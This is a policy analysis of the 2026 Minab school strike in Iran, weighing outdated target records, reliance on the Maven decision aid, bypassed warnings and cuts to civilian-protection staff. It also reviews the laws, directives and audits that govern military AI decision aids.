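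Public registers do little to fill this gap because they rely on press reports. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), attributes more than 160 deaths in the Minab strike in Iran to an AI "target recognition error". Other accounts attribute them to outdated data, which would need a different remedy. AI wrote the entry's summary, and the explanation beneath it is about mine detection and mentions no actual harm.

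Outsiders can't easily count the Pentagon's AI systems because the law exempts the department from the federal inventory of AI uses (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use*, 2024). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the department's office for overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Inspectors do examine some systems. *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026) lists a February 2026 evaluation of how the geospatial agency had integrated Maven, but the Maven report is classified.

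In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate AI failures. According to IANS, their letter cited the strike in Minab and the aborted operation against the Chinese ship. They also asked whether other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed.

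The senators wanted standards that ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No process can guarantee that, and a headquarters that promises it gives its analysts a reason to hide mistakes. The senators' question about undisclosed failures is more useful, but inspectors can answer it only if the files record where staff used AI. CENTCOM has said that it can't tell whether staff used AI for the strike that killed al-Rawi.

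## Investigating a harmful strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Reporters have traced much of what went wrong, but the Pentagon has not published its investigation. Testing the possible causes one at a time can show which of them mattered and which unpublished records would settle whether the others did.

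### What happened on 28 February

An investigator should first establish what hit the building and whether anyone had aimed at it. The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran that morning, school staff phoned parents to collect their children early, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Many parents were still on their way when the missiles struck. A teacher who survived said the first explosion came at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later.

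The missiles were almost certainly American. Photographs of fragments are consistent with Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Just Security points out that no other country in the war is known to use them. By 11 March, military investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). President Trump had blamed Iran, and his administration has still not accepted responsibility.

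The missiles seem to have hit their intended target. The school building was on a US target list, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. An investigator can therefore set aside the possibility of a stray missile and ask how the school became a target.

The death toll varies with the source and date. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and Associated Press gives Airwars' upper estimate as 168. In April, a prosecutor in Minab lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. The UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Early reports gave figures as high as 175,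 before forensic teams had used DNA to identify many of the victims.

### How a school stayed in the target database

The building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base. By 2016, a fence separated it from the base and it had its own entrance. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

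A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. A US official told the Associated Press that the finding did not spread widely enough between agencies, and that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded". An investigator would need to know whether the concerns reached anyone with the power to change the main record, to establish whether the systems failed to pass on a warning or someone read it and left the record alone.

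Kaine also wrote that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. Those revalidations may not have involved new checks, because a board can validate a target from the existing record. Only vetting examines the intelligence behind a target, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone vetted this one before the war.

Old imagery probably doesn't fully explain the strike. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence and the football pitch, but someone still had to compare it with older images or question the label. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that, without such a comparison, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone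 had asked for a comparison.

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets. Harici, a Turkish news site, reported that a senior officer had to approve each target before it could go on a strike list.

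### Six accounts of the cause

The main published accounts emphasise different failures.

| Account | What went wrong | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March | People relied on outdated intelligence | Not to blame |
| The New York Times, March | Central Command used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency | Officials thought new technology an unlikely cause |
| Los Angeles Times | The 2019 note sat in a system with no link to the target database | Might help to catch such errors in future |
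| Associated Press, July | One analyst's finding did not reach the people choosing targets | Not discussed |
| CNN, July | Senior commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Not a main explanation |
| Bloomberg, September | Flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI | Some staff expected Maven to catch outdated data |

The apparently conflicting reports from Semafor and Bloomberg could both be right, because over-reliance is a human failing. The software could have worked as designed while people trusted it to do something it couldn't. The later accounts also draw on more evidence, since Semafor's sources spoke within weeks of the strike and Bloomberg's had taken part in the Pentagon's review.

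Summaries of a strike can reduce several causes to one. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, lists outdated intelligence, staff cuts and reliance on AI under time pressure, but its headline names only AI. An official who read only the headline might replace the software without correcting the outdated intelligence.

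### Testing the causes one by one

For each possible cause, an investigator can imagine the same events without it and ask whether the missiles would still have hit the school. Lawyers call this a "but-for" test.

| Possible cause | Would the strike have happened without it? | Evidence that would help to show this |
|---|---|---|
| The outdated record | Almost certainly not | The record's edit history, and a list of who could open the 2019 note |
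| A recommendation from Maven | Probably, if the building was already on a target list | The date of the first nomination, and a rerun of the software with a corrected record |
| Reviewers' reliance on Maven | Unclear | What their screens showed, and what anyone had told them Maven could detect |
| Commanders' decision to bypass the warnings | Probably not | The wording of the warning, who approved the target, and how many other targets had the same warning |
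| The rush for targets | Unclear | The order in which analysts updated old records, and how fast they worked |
| Cuts to civilian-protection staff | Unclear | What the staff reviewed before the cuts, and when they would have received the target list |

An accident may need several failures at once, in which case preventing any one of them would have prevented it. Usually, though, preventing a failure would only have made the accident less likely. Suppose three checks were missing, and each would have had a 60 percent chance of catching the error, independently of the others. Restoring any one check would have left a 40 percent chance of the strike going ahead, while restoring all three would have left about 6 percent.

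An investigator using this test can also overlook a failure that mattered. Suppose two reviewers both skipped their checks. If either check would have prevented the strike, correcting one reviewer's failure is enough to change the outcome. But if both reviewers would have relied on the same wrong record, the strike would have happened even if one or both had done their checks. The investigator should therefore test combinations of changes, such as a proper review together with a new photograph.

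### The record and the recommendation

A correct record would probably have prevented the strike, because target developers would have had no reason to nominate a school. But "outdated data" is an incomplete explanation. Any large database contains old records, and this explanation leaves out everyone whose job was to update them or check them before use.

Maven's role is harder to establish because the sources conflict. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary assessment that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The same article quotes officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, but other summaries of Bloomberg's work say Maven failed to flag old intelligence. These are different failures, and investigators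 would need Maven's logs to determine whether either or both occurred.

In the letter, Kaine describes preselected target lists and asks why the school stayed on one for years. If people put it there before Maven was involved, the building would have been on the list even without Maven's recommendation. An investigator could check this by running the February version of the software twice, once with the old record and once with a corrected one. If the software recommends the building only with the old record, it repeated a human mistake, but if it recommends the building both times, the software itself is faulty.

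Maven could have contributed to the strike even without recommending the school, by helping staff prepare so many targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. If staff could have prepared only 300 by hand, for example, a minor naval base might not have made the first day's list, and analysts would have had longer to discover the school. Investigators could use the ranking of targets by priority to judge how likely the base was to have been left off.

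Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision in Minab. He is probably right, given the approval rules CNN's sources described, but identifying the officer who approved the strike would not show what that officer saw.

### The reviewers and the commanders

*Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to identify outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. They may have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the intelligence was current, which would be an error of omission caused by over-reliance.

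Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. If Maven had no function for detecting old records, the absence of an alert was not evidence that a record was current. An investigator would need to find out what led staff to think it was. A misleading training slide would put more responsibility on the organisation, while a clear warning in the manual would put more on the staff.

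Staff with less faith in Maven might still have approved the school as a target, because they could have reread the record and found nothing wrong in it. Investigators could test this by comparing the staff who approved the target with colleagues who did not expect Maven to catch outdated records. If those colleagues found many more such records in the same week, reliance on Maven affected whether staff caught them.

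A second test guards against hindsight bias, since the mistake looks obvious to anyone who knows the building was a school. The investigator can disguise the location, put the original folder among 50 others and give them to 20 analysts under the same time limit the original reviewer had. If 18 approve the target, retraining the original reviewer won't prevent the next mistake. If only two do, the original reviewer probably missed something that others would have seen.

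Investigators also have to reconcile Bloomberg's account with CNN's. Staff were apparently waiting for a warning from Maven when the databases already contained one. Perhaps the database warning did not appear on strike planners' screens, or perhaps so many Iranian records carried it that people stopped noticing. If 900 of 1,000 targets had the same alert, it would hardly have helped anyone decide which to check first. The approval logs and saved screens could distinguish these explanations.

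CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". If the commanders had held every flagged target until someone examined new evidence, the school would probably have survived. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's article, reports that images from December 2025 apparently showed many people playing in the yard.

According to the same article, some targets were based on intelligence about ten years old. If 1 to 3 percent of buildings change each year, as assumed for the warehouse record, a record that old has a 72 to 89 percent chance of still being right, well below the 95 percent threshold used for the warehouse. A commander could therefore have known that these records were too weak to justify a strike, without knowing that one of them was for a school.

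Time pressure may explain why nobody updated the record. CNN's sources said Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts first updated the targets that seemed most dangerous to US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. That order was reasonable, but many lower-priority targets still had old information when the strikes began.

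More time would have helped only if analysts had reached the Minab record and looked at new images. If it was 400th in the queue and they updated 20 records a day, they would have needed 20 days to reach it. The military had also reviewed the target in quieter years without correcting the record, so the rush can't be the whole explanation. It would have been simpler for commanders to leave unverified buildings off the first day's list than to delay the war, and a building will usually still be there a week later.

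### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

In late 2022, Congress directed the Pentagon to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help reduce harm to civilians. Hegseth cut the center heavily after taking charge of the Pentagon in 2025. Wes Bryant, who had led its assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its updates to no-strike lists.

The Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-protection official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

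Whether the full team would have caught the mistake depends partly on when it would have received the target list. At the rate assumed earlier of 18 checks per reviewer per day, the full team of ten could have checked 1,000 targets in about six days, while the one remaining official would have needed 56. If the list was ready a week before the war, the cuts may be why the mistake was missed. If commanders finished it the night before, even the full team would probably have left most of the targets unchecked.

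The staff could also have prevented the strike much earlier by adding the school to the no-strike list. But Bryant said people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there. The cuts stopped people from fixing this existing problem. The office's work plan might show whether the staff would have updated the list for Iran, and Minab in particular, before February 2026.

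A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. That may be right, but the claim needs evidence about this target. Human Rights Watch (2026) was more cautious in March. It noted that US forces had previously used teams to advise on civilians near a target, and said that weaker oversight, if confirmed, would suggest a breakdown in the process.

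### The military's inquiries

The military has two ways to examine a harmful strike. One is a battle damage assessment, which normally has three stages. In the first two, analysts establish what the weapon hit and how much damage it did. The third, usually done by the Defense Intelligence Agency, is a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The other way is to appoint an officer to interview those involved and determine what went wrong.

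Analysts finished the first two stages for Minab within a week. By early July nobody had ordered the third, according to three sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. One source said leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment after an agency assessment in 2025 contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. A US official said instead that a formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. The first source saw no obstacle to doing both.

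Either choice had drawbacks because US forces were still striking Iran. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews, which kept them from commanders who could have learned from them. A headquarters can warn other units that old building records may be wrong before it decides whether any individual was at fault. Central Command could have sent that warning within days, since officers had already identified outdated information as a cause.

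The inquiry was only partly independent. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a report in April. But Central Command, whose staff had approved the target, had commissioned the report and then held it for further review. An official said, perhaps correctly, that the failures went back years and needed more examination.

An inquiry into a harmful strike could lead to disciplinary action, which gives witnesses a reason to say little. After an aircraft crash, the US Air Force usually conducts a confidential safety investigation and a separate one whose findings it can release and use in legal proceedings. A similar arrangement for strikes could help people speak frankly about ignored alerts and skipped checks, while still letting the military punish deliberate breaches.

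After a US strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The Minab report has taken far longer. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Officials said it had been nearly complete for months. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has released it since.

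The public therefore still doesn't know whether anyone vetted the target, what Maven displayed, who bypassed the warnings or why no one acted on the 2019 finding. In July, Kaine asked Hegseth how analysts report doubts about a target and what happens after they do. Even if the Pentagon kept the details of Minab secret, the answers would show whether the same thing could happen to another building.

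### What changed after the strike

According to Erfan, Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target and for mistakes that human reviewers missed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

The new function addresses an important weakness if it can use evidence that the target database lacks. With access to recent images or the 2019 note, it might have flagged the school, but it would have found nothing inconsistent in the old record alone. Adding the function doesn't prove that Maven was at fault in February, since companies often add safeguards after accidents they did not cause.

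Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could check targets against public services such as Google Maps. That might have worked in Minab, where the school had a website. It would work less well in a village with no online presence, so staff should never treat a missing listing as evidence that a building is military.

Even an imperfect check could save staff a lot of work. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets are now civilian sites, and that the software flags 18 of them, along with 5 percent of the other targets. Staff would need about 34 hours to examine the 67 flagged targets at half an hour each, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. Two civilian sites would remain unflagged, so staff would still need to check a sample of the unflagged targets.

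Testing the function on Minab would not be enough, because its developers knew about that mistake when they built it. A better test would include other buildings whose use has changed and many whose use has not, and would give the software only the data available at an earlier date. Testers should report how many civilian sites the software misses as well as how many false alarms it raises.

Commanders reportedly bypassed the old alerts. A new one won't help if they can bypass it too, so it should lock approval, as on the redesigned target card. Staff who expected too much of Maven in February could also make the same mistake again, because the new alert would give them more reason to believe a target is safe when no alert appears.

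Neither of these changes restores the civilian-protection staff. People who know which schools, clinics and markets have opened near a base can add them to the no-strike list before a war begins, while there is still time to call someone or order a new photograph.

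## What the rules require and who enforces them

An investigator who finds that nobody checked a target properly next needs to establish whether anyone was required to. Several rules affect how people use decision aids, but most concern weapons or AI in general, and few let an outsider check whether staff follow them.

### The duty to verify a target

The most important obligation is that people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. It predates military AI and appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify targets as customary law, which binds every state.

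The duty to verify falls on people, so an officer can use a decision aid to help but can't hand the duty over to it. How much more checking the officer must do depends on what is practicable at the time. A crew with a missile 40 seconds away can do very little, while staff planning to strike a building next week can usually get a new photograph.

The duty is less clear when the commander has created the shortage of time. Suppose a headquarters has four reviewers on 12-hour shifts and wants to strike 1,000 buildings tomorrow. Each building gets less than three minutes of review, and the commander could argue that nothing more was feasible with that staff. A critic could answer that striking 100 buildings, with almost half an hour of review for each, was also feasible. The critic has the better argument if the other 900 buildings pose no immediate threat, but the law sets no minimum review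 time.

The protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt about whether a school or a house is in military use to presume that it is not. This rule protects a school only if someone has a doubt, and an analyst reading an outdated record that lists the school as a military base may have none.

Armed forces mostly enforce these duties on themselves. An honest mistake is seldom a war crime, because the main offence is attacking civilians intentionally. The International Criminal Court is unlikely to hear a case about a US strike in Iran, since neither country has joined it. Article 57 also doesn't require officers to record what they checked, so a prosecutor might find little to examine.

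### Directive 3000.09 and the gap for decision aids

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They blame this gap on the presumption that such systems preserve human judgement because a person still authorises the attack. They consider the presumption flawed because the software has already narrowed the person's choices by then.

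They want the Pentagon to extend the directive in four ways. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement that involves an AI-generated target. Operators would have to review each such target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. The system would keep readable logs that include the model's written reasoning. Lawyers would review decision aids the way they review new weapons.

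The logs and the named person would help any later investigation. The repeated reviews would take a lot of time and might add little. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each at four stages takes 2,000 hours, compared with 500 for a single stage, and four reviewers who read the same old record will all approve it. One review with new evidence would take less time and be more likely to find the mistake. A model's written reasoning is also a weak record of why it recommended something, because its output can include made-up justifications.

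A weapons directive may not be the best place for these rules. A missile's software might change every few years, while the language model inside Maven changed within months. Most of Maven's users also never propose a target. People already argue about the directive's terms. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

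In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to revise the directive and required a review every year after that. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* dates the memorandum to 6 June, which put the deadline in early September. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the new version. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to cover decision aids, but it does not prevent it from doing so.

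### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It applies to military AI in general, including decision aids. Under one provision, states should train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias.

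It is useful that the declaration's training provision covers people who approve the use of AI aids, because a commander who sees only a summary can over-rely on an aid as easily as an analyst can. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and no outside body inspects the training, so a state could meet the provision with a one-hour slide presentation. Even good courses don't eliminate over-reliance, as the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan showed.

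### The UN draft on autonomous weapons

A UN expert group has been drafting rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The group's draft includes language on detecting and correcting automation bias. This could demand more than the declaration's provision on training, because an armed force can't detect the bias without measuring it, for example by planting errors to see whether operators catch them.

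The group deals with weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operating them. A system that proposes a building for an officer to approve would probably fall outside its scope, even if the officer approved every proposal without reading it.

The draft has no legal force, and its future is uncertain. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome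 to opposition from Russia and the United States.

The states settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that drafting will continue until 2028 and that the expert group will recommend whether the text should be binding. A later meeting would still have to adopt it.

### JSP 936 in the United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, covers AI across British defence, not only in weapons. Under its human-centred principle, teams should consider a system's effects on people throughout the system's life. Those people can include the reviewers who have to keep up with the system and the civilians it might harm.

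The directive also requires people to own the risks of an AI system. Like the named owner in a hazard log, a risk owner gives an investigator somewhere to start. A risk owner who is responsible for the software can still miss outdated target data if another branch runs the database.

JSP 936 is an internal policy that binds the ministry's own people, and the ministry checks its own compliance. A British officer who ignores it may face discipline, but a family in another country can't rely on it as they could on a treaty or statute.

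### The American push for speed

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda that made faster adoption of AI its priority. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises them as a "wartime-speed" programme of seven leading projects, wider access to data and more computing power. The main memorandum, from the Department of War (2026), is subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance".

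The strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by "Responsible AI". The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and six broad commitments in 2021. In 2022 it published a plan with 64 lines of work to put them into practice. According to Defense One (2026), the new strategy has a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'" and makes a model's objectivity a main criterion for buying it. Responsible AI now also means using models without supplier limits on lawful military uses.

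None of this directly repeals the duty to test a system or train its users, and the 2022 plan still assigned responsibilities in January 2026. But "Responsible AI", which once meant safety and trustworthiness, now also means removing restrictions, so an officer who asks whether a system meets "Responsible AI" requirements could get an answer about its contract terms. The strategy also required the Pentagon's AI office to align existing policy with the new directives.

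The 2022 plan argued that people adopt AI faster when they trust it. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, the AI office's second-ranking official, similarly describes the office's 2025 move into the research and engineering branch as an opportunity "to move much more quickly". Some analysts had warned that the move could bury the office's work, since the office had previously reported to the deputy secretary.

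The memorandum of 6 June restored some requirements, at least on paper. It rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, and ordered a replacement policy within 90 days. It kept commanders accountable for lawful use and civil liberties. It also ordered a training curriculum on the limits of AI and standard methods for testing AI systems, both within 120 days.

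It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct problems. Read broadly, this would require a headquarters to find out whether its strikes were right. The definition of "AI incident response" covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, so it might not cover an analyst accepting a wrong label from software that is working as usual. The public text defines this term but never uses it.

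The Pentagon has fewer staff for independent testing. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that Hegseth cut the civilian posts in the central weapons-testing office from 126 to 30, starting in May 2025, and projected savings of $300 million a year. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

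### What the Government Accountability Office found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out its Responsible AI policy. The central AI office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies must apply it and find the staff to do so. This arrangement keeps the work close to the people who use each system, but it also lets organisations interpret the same rule differently.

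The AI office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, as Oliverio also reported. Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the rest during its restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In the same month the department counted 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the true number was higher. If the three staff did nothing but review those uses, each use would get about two working days a year, or about six if all ten posts were filled.

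A council that coordinates the policy across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that, during that time, officials in four parts of the department had problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The council has resumed its meetings but has no charter, so no rule sets how often it must meet. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

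GAO also surveyed ten services and agencies in summer 2025 and asked each about one use of AI.

| Question about the chosen system | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs in service? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI commitments? | 4 said none did |

The three "didn't know" answers are worrying, because an office that doesn't know who monitors a system can't expect to hear when it starts to fail. The Marine Corps respondent added that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much targeting work happens. An Air Force respondent said that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models.

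GAO warned that ten cases can't represent the whole department, and the answers don't show that any system was unsafe. Eisner (2026) draws a suitably modest conclusion in the headline, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and a solution to the division's staffing problem. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, but GAO can't force it to act. GAO had earlier recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's older recommendations on AI.

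Outsiders may also struggle to learn whom to hold responsible. After the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, its website listed only two leaders. Vincent reports that in November 2026 Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven programme.

### Would any rule have caught an outdated target?

The rules can be compared by whether they would expose an error like the one in Minab, where a database still listed a school as military years after civilians moved into the building. A rule could do this by requiring staff to record what they checked, a reviewer to examine the target, or testers to include outdated data.

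| Rule | Whom it binds | Record | Reviewer | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify | All states at war | None | Yes, as far as feasible | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | None for decision aids | None for decision aids | None for decision aids |
| Political Declaration | No one, legally | Of how developers built the system | Trained users, but no check of each target | Of the system |
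| UN draft | No one yet | Nothing in force | Nothing in force | Nothing in force |
| JSP 936 | UK defence | Of the system's risks | A risk owner, but no check of each target | Of the system |
| June 2026 memorandum | US national security agencies | None for each target | Trained users, but no check of each target | Of the system |

Only the duty to verify requires someone to check the particular building. That person would have missed the mistake if they had only reread the old record. Tests of the system might have helped if the testers had included outdated records, but none of these rules clearly requires them to.

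A short rule aimed at this problem could require a named person to see dated evidence of a building's present use, from a source other than the target record, before the building goes on a strike list. Suppose 300 of 1,000 buildings lack such evidence, and examining a new image of each takes ten minutes. Following the rule would then take 50 hours of work, or one shift for about six people with normal breaks. An inspector could enforce it by counting the buildings on the list that have no date or name beside them, without judging anyone's motives.

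Staff could still satisfy the rule with an uninformative photograph, so the inspector should also examine a sample of the evidence.

### Binding rules or commanders' discretion

Supporters of binding rules can point to how easily policies change. In 2026 one sentence in a presidential memorandum withdrew the previous administration's guidance. A treaty or statute is harder to discard. It also helps junior staff, because a captain who wants to delay a strike can cite a legal requirement instead of asking a general to trust a hunch. In a press release that Løvold quotes, Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk. She listed "AI in the targeting cycle" among the technologies already in use.

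The case for leaving checks to commanders is that they know the circumstances. A check that makes sense before striking a warehouse could get a ship's crew killed by delaying its response to an incoming missile. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. The UN group will still be drafting in 2028, and Maven's models may have changed several times by then. Commanders already have to obey the law of war, and an enemy may ignore any new treaty.

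A treaty on decision aids would also be hard to verify. Foreign inspectors can count missiles, but no government is likely to let them watch its staff review targets. National laws look more promising because Congress can pass them without Russia's consent and US inspectors general can read classified files. Congress has already ordered a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, though Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing before the framework is ready.

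The argument for discretion is strongest for decisions that depend on the battlefield, such as how many missed launchers would justify the risk of hitting one occupied house. It is much weaker for record-keeping, because a headquarters can note the date of its evidence, who examined it and whether software proposed the target, whatever the enemy is doing. Without those notes, nobody can tell whether a commander used discretion well. A statute could therefore require these records and current evidence for every planned strike on a building, and let commanders set the risk thresholds within the law of war.

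A requirement for a new photograph before a strike would need an exception for emergencies. A commander who learns that a launcher inside a building is about to fire should be able to strike without waiting for the photograph, and record the reason afterwards. If a headquarters used that exception for 400 of its first 1,000 targets, an inspector would have good reason to ask how many of those strikes were really emergencies.
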